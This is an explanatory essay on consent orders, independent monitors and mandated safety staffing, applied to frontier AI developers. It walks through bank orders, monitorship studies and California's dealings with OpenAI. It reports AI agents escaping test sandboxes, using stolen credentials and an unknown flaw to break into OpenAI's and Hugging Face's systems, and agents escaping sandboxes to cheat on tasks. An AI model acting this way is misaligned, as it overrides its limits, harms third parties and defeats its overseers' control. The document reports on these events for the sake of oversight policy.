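# Consent orders, independent monitors and mandated safety staffing for AI companies

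## What the orders are and where AI companies stand

A consent order is a binding order that a company accepts without a trial. It usually requires the company to change how it works, and the company often admits no fault. When a court issues the order, lawyers call it a consent decree. Authorities have used these orders and similar ones on banks, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, utilities, drug makers and technology companies, usually after an accident or a fraud had led them to distrust the company. Many orders place an outside monitor in the company, and some also require it to hire safety or compliance staff. Lawyers and scholars have long argued over whether any of this changes conduct or merely produces paperwork, and since the summer of 2026 that argument has extended to companies that build artificial intelligence.

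### The instruments

On August 26, 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled with a group of American states that had accused it of designing its apps to addict children and hiding the risks. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to redesign parts of both apps for minors, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). A federal judge pressed the lawyers on the deal's details and approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

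Three weeks earlier a judge in New Mexico had imposed similar changes without Meta's agreement. He ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community, and issued a five-year decree. It covers teenagers' time on the apps, adults' contact with minors and Meta's AI chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The state needed two trials to get the decree, and Meta says it will appeal. Settlements appeal to authorities largely because a company that has signed one has much less room to fight it afterwards, but they also mean that no court decides what happened.

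Prosecutors can also get promises from a company much like those in a consent order, but a company that breaks them faces a criminal case. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and suspend them while the company keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they hold off on filing charges.

A compliance officer is an employee whose job is to see that the company obeys the law and any order it is under. A staffing order requires a company to appoint named officers, or to hire or keep a stated number of safety or compliance staff. A monitor is an outside person or firm, appointed under an order or settlement, who checks whether the company keeps its terms and reports to the authority. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the securities markets, define a monitor as "an independent third party who assesses and monitors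 a company's adherence" to an agreement meant to keep the misconduct from recurring (Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli 2019, in *The Guide to Monitorships*). Authorities usually turn to a monitor when they lack confidence that the company can put itself right, the law professor Veronica Root Martinez writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog.

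### A simple order

The parts are easiest to see in a small example. Developer A is an invented company. It is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it has 3,000 employees, 120 of them in safety (4 percent). Its AI agents are programs that pursue a task through many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. In the past year these agents left their test environment six times. Suppose a regulator investigates, and Developer A agrees to an order with these terms:

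1. Finding: the agents left the test environment six times in twelve months. Developer A neither admits nor denies that its controls were at fault.
2. Duties: within 90 days the company adopts a written containment procedure and trains its engineers in it. From then on it logs every escape.
3. Named officer: one executive, whose name appears in the order, answers for the duties.
4. Monitor: an outside firm that the regulator approves checks the procedure, the training records and the log.
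5. Reports: the officer writes to the regulator every quarter, and the monitor writes separately twice a year.
6. Penalty: the company pays a fixed sum for each duty it misses.
7. End date: the order lapses after three years, unless the regulator shows that the company has broken it.

The finding determines the purpose of the duties. The officer gives the regulator one person to call when something goes wrong, and the monitor gives it a way to check what that person says. Without a monitor, the regulator must rely mostly on the company's own account. New Mexico seems to have seen this risk, since it asked the court to appoint an independent monitor over Meta. Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) describes an order that requires Meta to report on its own progress in writing twice a year, but mentions a monitor only among the state's requests. The penalty gives a breach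 consequences, and the end date gives the company a reason to behave well enough to be released from the order.

A year later in this example, Developer A has adopted the procedure, trained every engineer, appointed its officer and filed each report on time. Its agents have escaped the test environment six more times, and it has logged all six escapes. The company has not violated the order, because the order never required it to reduce the escapes. This is paper compliance, which means meeting an order's terms with policies, titles and reports while the conduct that prompted the order stays the same. It doesn't require bad faith, since the engineers may have read the procedure carefully and found that it didn't help.

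Something similar came up at the states' trial against Meta, although no order was involved. The head of Instagram had publicly promoted a feature called "Take a Break", but an internal document put its use at 1.8 percent of teenagers, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. An inspector who checked only whether the feature existed would have passed it.

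### Monitors and their near relatives

Outsiders work inside companies under several titles, which are a poor guide to what they do. It is more useful to know who appoints them, who pays them and who they report to.

| | Who appoints them | Who pays them | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The authority or the court, often from names the company proposes | The company | The authority or the court |
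| Auditor | The company | The company | The company's board or managers, plus anyone a law or contract adds |
| Resident examiner | The government agency that employs them | The agency, often out of fees that banks pay | The agency |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by invitation | Whoever the two sides agree on | The company, and the public as far as the agreement allows |

A resident examiner is a government bank supervisor assigned continuously to one large bank, whether or not the bank has done anything wrong. A monitor, by contrast, arrives only after misconduct and leaves when the order ends. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* recounts that Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November 2026.

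The company pays both the monitor and the auditor, but a monitor must report embarrassing findings to the authority, even if the company wants more time. An auditor's ordinary duty is to tell the client. An embedded evaluator may be as skilled and frank as a monitor, but is there at the company's invitation, and no authority has ordered the company to renew that invitation.

### From bank orders to corporate monitors

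Much of the modern pattern comes from banking. In 1966 Congress gave federal bank regulators the power to order a bank to cease and desist from unsafe practices. If the bank agrees to the terms without a hearing, the order is called a consent order. The regulator doesn't need a criminal charge to issue one, and its own examiners can check whether the bank complies.

Court-ordered outside supervision has a different history. From the sixteenth century, English courts appointed special masters, usually private lawyers, law professors or retired judges, to audit accounts, hold hearings and calculate damages, as Barkow and colleagues recount. American judges later used special masters to oversee the reform of public institutions such as schools and prisons. The Justice Department also extended the approach to labor unions influenced by organized crime. Between 1982 and 2004 it brought at least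 20 civil suits against unions under federal racketeering law, and in almost all of them a court appointed an outsider to oversee reforms. Some of these trustees had broad powers, but most gathered facts and reported them to the judge.

The device reached an ordinary company, the brokerage Prudential Securities, in 1994. The firm had used inflated returns to sell an oil and gas fund to thousands of investors, and had paid some of those returns out of new investors' money. Prosecutors deferred the charges, in what some lawyers regard as the first deferred prosecution agreement. In exchange, the firm took an "independent ombudsman" onto its board for three years and set up a hotline for anonymous complaints. It had to report criminal conduct to the ombudsman, who reported to the Justice Department every quarter. The agreement contained most of the terms in Developer A's order, but it relied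 on a suspended prosecution instead of a fixed penalty.

During the 2000s, the Justice Department and other regulators also began to reward companies that hired law firms to investigate the companies' own misconduct and handed over the results. The use of monitors grew in the same years, and private lawyers came to do much of the government's work before and after settlements. Summarizing the limited research on how well monitors work, Martinez writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that violations may fall while a monitor is in place, but the effect often fades after the monitor leaves.

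### Where AI companies stand

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable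 Relief*, which opened the state's suit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, some of them weeks old, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside inquiry did not go back that far, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, to analyze only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That limit may have been a sensible way to finish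 a 91-page analysis by late August, but it was chosen by the company under investigation. In a monitorship, the order sets the scope, and an authority concerned about the missed warnings could have included them.

Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Defending the company, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major lab has identified the same problem.

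According to California, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* makes clear. The figure is far higher than Developer A's six escapes, but the two are hard to compare because a company that looks harder will also find more.

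No frontier developer appears to be under a government-appointed monitor for the safety of its models as of early December 2026. Google and Meta, which both train frontier models, have outside overseers for other reasons. As part of an antitrust remedy, a technical committee appointed by the Justice Department oversees how Google shares search results and data (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). In September, a judge in a separate antitrust case about online advertising ordered Google to appoint a compliance monitor for six years. *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup* (The News International, 2026) calls this monitor "internal". If that is accurate, the role may be closer to that of a compliance officer than an outside monitor.

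Meta's settlement with the states calls for an "independent auditor" with broad access to the company's information and the right to speak to the attorneys general, NPR reports. Despite the title, the role is a monitor's when judged by who receives the findings. The auditor covers the safety of children on social media. New Mexico's decree is more relevant to the behavior of AI models because it requires Meta to keep its chatbots out of romantic or sexualized exchanges with children in the state, but it does not cover agents that break out of a test.

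AI developers' promises about their models are so far mostly voluntary. Six companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in the leading labs. Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Federal proposals for mandatory audits and evaluations had not become law by the end of November, according to Tam, in *United States*, and the annual independent audits that Illinois has introduced do not begin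 until 2028.

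## Deciding whether an order is likely to change conduct

The simplest way to punish a company is to fine it. An authority that also imposes a monitor, named officers and reporting duties expects that a fine alone would not change the company much. Whether it is right depends largely on why the company misbehaved.

### When a fine is not enough

In *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, the law professors Arlen and Kahan argue that the law should give companies a financial reason to police their employees, because a company can help the government catch and deter offenders among them. A company that polices itself, reports what it finds and cooperates should face a much smaller fine than one that looks away. If managers run the company in its shareholders' interest, they will compare the cost of good policing with the fine they risk without it and choose the policing, so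 prosecutors don't need to tell them how to organize it.

Managers can gain personally from weak policing even when it may hurt shareholders. Arlen and Kahan call this problem "policing agency costs". (An agent here is a manager acting for shareholders, not an AI program.) In their example, a health care executive's pay depends heavily on the year's profits. Under a loose compliance program, managers abroad can sign consulting deals with favored doctors, whose hospitals then buy more from the company. The deals may be bad for shareholders overall because they expose the company to prosecution for bribery. But the executive can probably keep the bonus unless someone shows that he willfully caused the lapse. Some managers also resist oversight because it limits their power, even if they intend to obey the law.

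An executive's interests can differ greatly from those of the shareholders. Suppose an executive at Developer A, the invented AI company, can release a model two months early by skimping on containment. The company would earn an extra $20 million but run a one-in-ten risk of a $500 million fine, an expected cost of $50 million, so the shareholders would lose $30 million on average. The executive would receive a $2 million bonus. She owns 0.1 percent of the shares, so her part of the expected fine is only $50,000, and she skimps. The expected fine would have to be about $2 billion, 40 times as large, to cost her as much as she gains from the bonus. An order that made her personally answerable for containment, or gave the decision to somebody else, could prevent this without such a large fine.

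Arlen and Kahan therefore think that an order should either place precise duties on specific people who expect to answer for breaching them, or shift the policing to people with less to gain from neglecting it, such as outside directors or a monitor. They see little use in orders that aim to improve a company's governance in general. By this standard, Developer A's order is flawed because it names an officer but makes the company pay the penalties. Unless the officer also faces consequences for a missed duty, the order has the same weakness as the fine.

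They also describe three circumstances in which managers' private interests are probably not the problem, so that fines should be enough:

- A controlling shareholder has the power and the motive to keep managers in line.
- Senior managers reported the suspected wrongdoing before anyone threatened to expose it, and then cooperated fully.
- The company has since changed fundamentally, for instance because it has new owners.

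Prosecutors have been much less selective. Arlen and Kahan cite a count of 157 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with public companies or their subsidiaries between 1997 and 2011, 91 of which required compliance reforms. When they wrote, Justice Department policy encouraged such reforms for any offender whose compliance program had been deficient. They consider this misguided and think industry-wide rules are usually better than duties written for one offender, because such rules also reach companies that nobody has caught, and because regulators tend to know more about an industry than the prosecutors who draft these agreements.

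The argument is persuasive for bribery, which the law already forbids to everyone. It is harder to apply to frontier developers, whose safety promises are still mostly voluntary, so an order may be the only binding duty available. Arlen and Kahan also doubt that authorities should often punish a company for lax policing when no new offense has occurred, partly because an untested compliance program is easy to misjudge. That caution makes less sense if the next offense could do very great harm.

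### How an order can produce only show

Skeptics doubt that compliance duties achieve much even when the authority picks the right company, and Arlen and Kahan cite two of them. In a 1999 article, the legal scholar William Laufer described "cosmetic compliance", in which a company adopts a program solely to reduce its own liability. He warned that such programs could lead to more crime if authorities are lenient toward companies that have them. A company that expects a lighter penalty if someone is caught has less reason to prevent the offense. Kimberly Krawiec, another law professor, argued in 2003 that internal compliance programs do not effectively deter corporate crime.

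The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a less cynical route to a similar result. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that left their obligations unclear. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they signaled attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. Judges gradually came to treat them as evidence of compliance. Both the personnel managers who write such policies and the judges who read them may sincerely believe in them.

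If Arlen and Kahan are right, violations should fall where managers had been profiting from lax policing and the order changes who decides or who pays. Violations should rise again after the order ends if the old incentives return. If Krawiec and Laufer are right, the company will produce policies and training while violations stay level or even rise. Edelman's work suggests that the new offices may outlive the order because everyone will by then regard them as normal, but an authority could not infer anything about conduct from their survival.

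In all of these cases, the company can show an inspector a compliance office and a written program. Arlen and Kahan note that authorities can easily check whether the office exists, but not the attention, commitment and courage of the people in it. A program that exists only on paper is easier to recognize after a real violation has tested it. Developer A's agents escape often enough to test its program every few months. When a company's main danger is one rare and very large accident, its regulator has much less evidence for judging its program.

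### What happened to violations at companies with monitors

Ford and Hess (2009) report that some people called settlements with monitors a "stroke of genius" because the government could get everything it would want from a conviction. For years, the evidence for and against this view was mostly anecdote and theory. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) then published *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, which they believe is the first large-sample study of whether monitors reduce later violations.

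One study covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department reached with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. Financial companies made up a quarter of the sample and health care companies a fifth. The most common offense was bribery of foreign officials, which accounted for 67 of the agreements and 27 of the monitors. The agreements lasted 30 months on average.

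The study counted later violations using a database of cases that ended in a penalty, which the nonprofit Good Jobs First compiles from the records of 47 federal agencies. The count excludes Alpha Natural Resources, whose 3,840 violations would have distorted the averages. The other companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019, a mean of 46 per company and a median of 20. About 37 percent of these concerned employment, such as unpaid wages or unsafe workplaces, 25 percent concerned the environment, and only 2 percent concerned foreign bribery. The study therefore measures general lawfulness much more than whether a company repeated the offense that led to the monitor.

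Gallo and colleagues then divided each company's history into four stages: before the offense ended, between the offense and the agreement, during the agreement, and after it. For each stage, they asked whether violations had changed differently at companies with monitors than at companies that had signed agreements without one. Because this difference-in-differences design compares changes rather than levels, a company that always has more violations than another does not distort the result.

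While the agreement ran, companies with monitors had 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than companies without them. Gallo and colleagues repeated the comparison after matching companies in several ways. The percentages below follow from their published estimates, and the ranges reflect different versions of the same test.

| Comparison | Violations during the monitor's term | Violations afterwards (no estimate statistically significant) |
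|---|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% lower | 3–10% lower |
| Companies grouped by similar size, payment, board and disclosure | 23–25% lower | 10–14% lower |
| Companies weighted to resemble one another | 25–32% lower | From 9% lower to 2% higher |
| Agreements with similar wording | 18–19% lower | About 2% lower |

The fall during the monitor's term appears in every row, but in the last row it is significant only at the looser 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent.

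Gallo and colleagues conclude that violations return to their old level after the monitor leaves. Their figures are compatible with this but don't establish it. In the simplest version of the test, violations were about 9 percent lower after the agreement, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 26 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. In the same test, violations were 23 percent lower during the monitor's term, with an interval from 6 to 37 percent lower. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown a lasting benefit.

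The effect is also smaller in absolute terms than Gallo and colleagues suggest. They estimate 8 to 12 fewer violations per company by applying the percentage reduction to the average of 46 violations, but that average covers 20 years, while the average monitorship lasted 31 months. A typical company would have had about six violations in that time, so the monitor would have prevented one or two.

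### What the monitor added to the agreement

All 193 companies had signed an agreement, and most had promised to set up or improve a compliance program. The study can therefore show what a monitor adds to an agreement, but it has no group of similar offenders without an agreement. Its closest substitute is a comparison of the unmonitored companies with their own past. Their violations were no lower during the agreement than before it, which is roughly what a skeptic like Krawiec would expect. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how these companies would have behaved if prosecutors had only fined them.

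Some requirements seem to have mattered more than others. Companies required to change their boards, such as by adding a committee or more independent directors, had about 19 percent fewer violations during the agreement and 15 percent fewer afterwards than companies without that requirement. Companies required to tighten accounting controls had about 26 percent fewer violations in both periods. Those required to have a compliance program had 24 percent fewer during the agreement, but the difference afterwards was not significant.

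If those figures reflect cause and effect, a change in who oversees the managers may last longer than a monitor's visit, as Arlen and Kahan's theory suggests. But Gallo and colleagues did not design the study to test this. Companies that received accounting duties were already improving before the agreement took effect, so the duties can't explain all the difference. The later figure for board changes is significant only at the 10 percent level.

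Gallo and colleagues also looked for changes in company culture that might explain how monitors reduce violations. They used a machine-learning method to build a list of words related to ethics and compliance, then measured how often these words came up in the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, where executives speak without a script. During the monitor's term, the measure rose by 24 to 28 percent relative to the other companies. The article describes a decline after the monitor left, but the estimates in its tables are slightly higher for the later years, though too imprecise to be statistically significant. Companies whose monitors had done the job before or stayed longer had more lasting gains in this measure, but not fewer violations.

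A rise in talk about compliance is hard to interpret. Executives have an obvious reason to discuss compliance when their company has a monitor on site, and analysts have an obvious reason to ask about it. Edelman's symbolic structures could produce such a rise.

### Who gets a monitor, and why that matters

Prosecutors assign monitors selectively. Companies that had disclosed their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. Companies that paid the most to settle were 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than those that paid the least. Monitors were more common where the agreement changed the board or required extra cooperation, and less common where more of the directors were independent. Company size, debt and profitability made no clear difference.

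Prosecutors seem to share Arlen and Kahan's view that companies that report their own misconduct need less supervision. They did not appear to give credit for a new chief executive, although that is a smaller change than the new ownership Arlen and Kahan had in mind.

Monitors could look less effective than they are if prosecutors assign them to the companies most likely to offend again. Without a monitor, those companies would have done worse than the others. If a monitor kept such a company level with the rest, a comparison of companies with and without monitors wouldn't show the improvement.

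It could also make monitors look better, because prosecutors may have caught some of these companies at an unusually bad time, after which things would have improved anyway. But that kind of improvement should last, and this one apparently didn't. A more serious problem is that companies with monitors were under more pressure of every kind. They had paid more, 78 percent had to change their boards (against 40 percent of the others), and 97 percent had to improve their compliance programs (against 75 percent). Prosecutors could also revive the case until the agreement ended, which was typically when the monitor left, so the figures would look much the same if violations fell because managers feared prosecution.

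Matching deals with part of this, because it compares companies whose agreements resembled each other. The change of administration also helps, because the Obama administration used monitors widely and the first Trump administration pulled back, so whether a company got one depended partly on who was in office. Gallo and colleagues also calculated that unmeasured differences between the two groups would have to be between 2 and 32 times as strong as the measured ones, depending on the assumptions, to explain away the whole effect. The high end of that range would be very reassuring, but the low end is less so, because outsiders can measure little about a company's intentions.

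One result in the tables calls for more caution than the article expresses. When Gallo and colleagues grouped companies by size, payment, board and disclosure, those that later received a monitor already had about 17 percent fewer violations, relative to the others, between the offense and the agreement. This suggests that part of the improvement may have begun before any monitor arrived, though the estimate is borderline significant and the other comparisons don't show the same difference.

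The database records only violations that an agency found and penalized, so the count would also fall if agencies looked less closely because a monitor was in place. The researchers examined inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant drop overall. Among companies that the agency ever inspected, however, inspections were about 23 percent lower during the monitor's term. That drop is about as large as the fall in violations, though it narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10 percent level. A monitor could also raise the count by uncovering offenses that would have stayed hidden, in which case the true improvement would be larger than the recorded one.

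On balance, violations probably fall somewhat while a monitor is present, and the monitor probably causes part of that decline. The size of that part is much less certain.

### The cost to innovation

Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitorship costs the company $30 million to $50 million on average, including the monitor's team. That would be a lot to pay if it prevented only one or two recorded violations, mostly unrelated to the original offense. Prosecutors presumably hope to prevent something more serious. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Martinez warns that without clearer standards and better measures of behavior, monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability".

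Having a monitor may also make a company less innovative. In the years after the monitor left, companies that had had one applied for about 43 percent fewer patents than the others. (The article reports the difference as 43 patents, but the underlying estimate is logarithmic.) The total value of their patents, judging by how share prices reacted when the government granted them, was 56 percent lower. Research spending had already dropped during the monitor's term, by about 1 percent of the company's assets a year. Gallo and colleagues suggest that supervised companies avoid risky projects, and that the lost opportunities may be one reason managers lose interest in compliance afterwards.

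All three estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, so the finding needs confirmation. It would also be hard to interpret at a frontier developer, because a company can end up with fewer patents whether it abandons a dangerous line of research or a useful one. The regulator might be pleased to have ended dangerous research, but it couldn't tell from patent counts whether it had done so.

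### What this would mean for Developer A

At last year's rate of six escapes, Developer A would have 18 over the three years of the order. If a monitor reduced them by 18 to 25 percent, the order would prevent between 3 and 4.5 of them, and about 14 would still occur. If the effect vanished when the order ended, the monitor would have prevented 11 to 15 percent of the 30 escapes expected over five years.

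A regulator would have trouble detecting a drop from 18 escapes to 14 over three years. If escapes happen independently at a steady average rate of six a year, a company that changed nothing would still record 14 or fewer in three years about one time in five. Even with 59 monitored companies, Gallo and colleagues could barely distinguish the effect from chance. A regulator with one company would need to see a much larger change, or have better evidence than a count of escapes.

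These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast, since the study covers listed companies between 2001 and 2019, and none of its categories of violation resembles an AI agent breaking out of a test. The agreements were also all backed by possible prosecution, which a regulator's consent order may lack. Of the monitors whose background Gallo and colleagues could trace, 86 percent had a law degree and 72 percent had been prosecutors. People with that background know how to find out who approved a payment, but they may be less able to judge whether a sandbox is secure. Escapes also differ greatly in importance, so preventing four trivial ones would be a poor result if the fifth reached another company's systems.

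The biggest difference is what the company has to do to improve. Managers who have been tolerating bribes can usually stop, and a monitor gives them a reason to. Developer A's managers can't keep the agents contained just by deciding to. If the escapes happen because an executive cut testing time, Arlen and Kahan's reasoning applies, and a monitor who can report her might help quickly. If they happen because the engineers don't yet know how to contain the agents, more supervision will mostly produce better records of the escapes. In that case, the regulator would do better to restrict what Developer A may test until the engineers find a solution. The regulator should find out which cause it is dealing with before it drafts the order.

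## Finding the legal power to bind an AI company

Even if a regulator knows why a company misbehaved, it needs a law that lets it intervene. American bank regulators have an unusually broad one, section 1818(b) of title 12 of the US Code, which is a useful comparison for authorities' powers over AI developers. In the United States those powers are much narrower, and most come from laws written to deal with charities, advertising or local hazards.

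### What a bank regulator can order

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a regulator can act when it believes that a bank has engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice" or has broken a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the agency. It can also act when it has reasonable cause to think the bank is about to do so. *Cease-and-Desist Actions* (2022), from the enforcement manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, gives an example in which the same people own four banks and have misused three of them through self-dealing. The FDIC could ban all four banks from making loans or paying fees to the owners, although nothing has yet gone wrong at the fourth.

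The FDIC starts a contested case with a notice of charges, a public document that states the facts and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. An administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision, but the FDIC's board decides the case. The agency only has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not. A bank that loses can appeal to a federal court.

The order can do much more than forbid the bad practice. Under the statute, as reproduced in Davis Polk (2023), the regulator can restrict the bank's growth, cancel contracts, and require the bank to employ qualified officers or employees, whom the regulator may insist on approving. A catch-all clause adds any other action the regulator considers appropriate. The list doesn't name monitors, but the catch-all clause probably covers them, and a regulator with its own examiners needs them less.

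The FDIC's manual matches the terms of an order to the bank's problems. A bank that has broken consumer law may have to retain a qualified compliance officer, have that officer report to the board at least quarterly, and review how many compliance staff it needs. If its internal controls are weak, it may have to pay for an outside audit that verifies records directly.

In severe cases the FDIC can issue a temporary order that binds the bank at once, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. The FDIC can do this if, for example, the bank's records are so incomplete that the FDIC cannot determine its financial condition. A regulator with a similar power could stop tests at Developer A, the invented AI company, if its logs were too poor to show what its agents had done.

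### Why banks consent

A bank that consents gives up its hearing and its right to appeal. In return, it avoids a long and expensive proceeding, and the FDIC may let it sign without admitting or denying the misconduct. But the bank cannot deny the misconduct outright, and the FDIC still needs evidence for its findings.

A bank would rarely gain much by refusing to consent to a proposed order, because the agency that wrote the order also decides the contested case. If the bank breaches the order, the FDIC can fine the bank, ask a federal court to enforce the order, or remove the officials responsible and bar them from banking. It can also end the bank's deposit insurance, which would drive away most depositors. The power to remove officials meets Arlen and Kahan's demand that specific people expect to be held responsible for a breach.

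A regulator's power in a contested case determines how much it can get by consent. Unlike a bank, Developer A has no deposit insurance to lose, and its regulator may have to prove its case in an ordinary court. Suppose the order would cost the company $30 million, and fighting it would cost $10 million in legal fees. If the regulator has an even chance of winning, refusing costs Developer A $25 million on average, so it refuses. If the regulator would win nine times in ten, refusing costs $37 million on average, so it signs.

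### California's memorandum with OpenAI

The most detailed safety agreement between an American authority and a frontier developer came from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object, in exchange for promises that the California Department of Justice (2025) set out in a memorandum of October 27. Several clauses concern safety:

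- Clause 8: on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- Clause 9: the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees safety in the development and release of models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions.
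- Clause 10: the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may observe all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything further that they are given about AI safety.
- Clause 11: the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before making any material change to this authority.
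- Clause 13: the company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Clause 14: within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Clause 17: the company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Clause 18: senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations.
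- Clauses 19 and 20: the nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to certain transactions, such as a change of control or a move out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review them and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs.

Clause 11 is stronger than anything in Developer A's order, which only lets the monitor check and report. It also follows Arlen and Kahan's advice to move decisions away from managers who profit from neglecting safety. But the committee decides whether to use the power, and the state cannot force it to use it. The other committee members may also sit on the company's board, where they share responsibility for its commercial success.

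The state's own powers are weaker. It can send experts to examine a change of control at OpenAI's expense, but the memorandum gives it no similar right for a sandbox. The memorandum also doesn't provide for a monitor, a minimum number of safety staff, a deadline for reporting incidents or a penalty. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge would have to decide what OpenAI owed for a breach. The agreement has an advantage over an order with an end date because it lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

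Bonta had bargaining power because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction, so his power was greatest before he signed. He cannot count on another such chance, and he may not get one at all from a developer that has never been a charity.

### How OpenAI has kept the memorandum

Bonta defended the deal the day after it was signed, saying his office had won concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

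The best evidence for that view comes from Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. The campaign welcomes this but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee intervened. The requests show that the committee has used its power, but without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped anything dangerous.

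The campaign doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the campaign could find no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. Clause 13 gives the nonprofit the right to ask for such help but doesn't require it to do so. OpenAI had also not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October, but it had appointed two new directors to both boards. Each of them runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

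Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the warning signs in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during testing. But its broader authority also covers development, so it could arguably have demanded safer tests if it had known enough to ask.

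Earlier, in May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations had asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that evidence from the Musk trial showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

So far the public record contains little proof that OpenAI has broken the memorandum, partly because so many of its terms cover who may decide something or attend a meeting. OpenAI can honor all of those terms while its agents keep escaping.

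### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. On September 29 it served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 it sued the OpenAI nonprofit and its public benefit corporation in San Francisco Superior Court.

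The state brought two claims, neither for breach of the memorandum. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests models and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which New Mexico proved against Meta. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, IBTimes UK reports.

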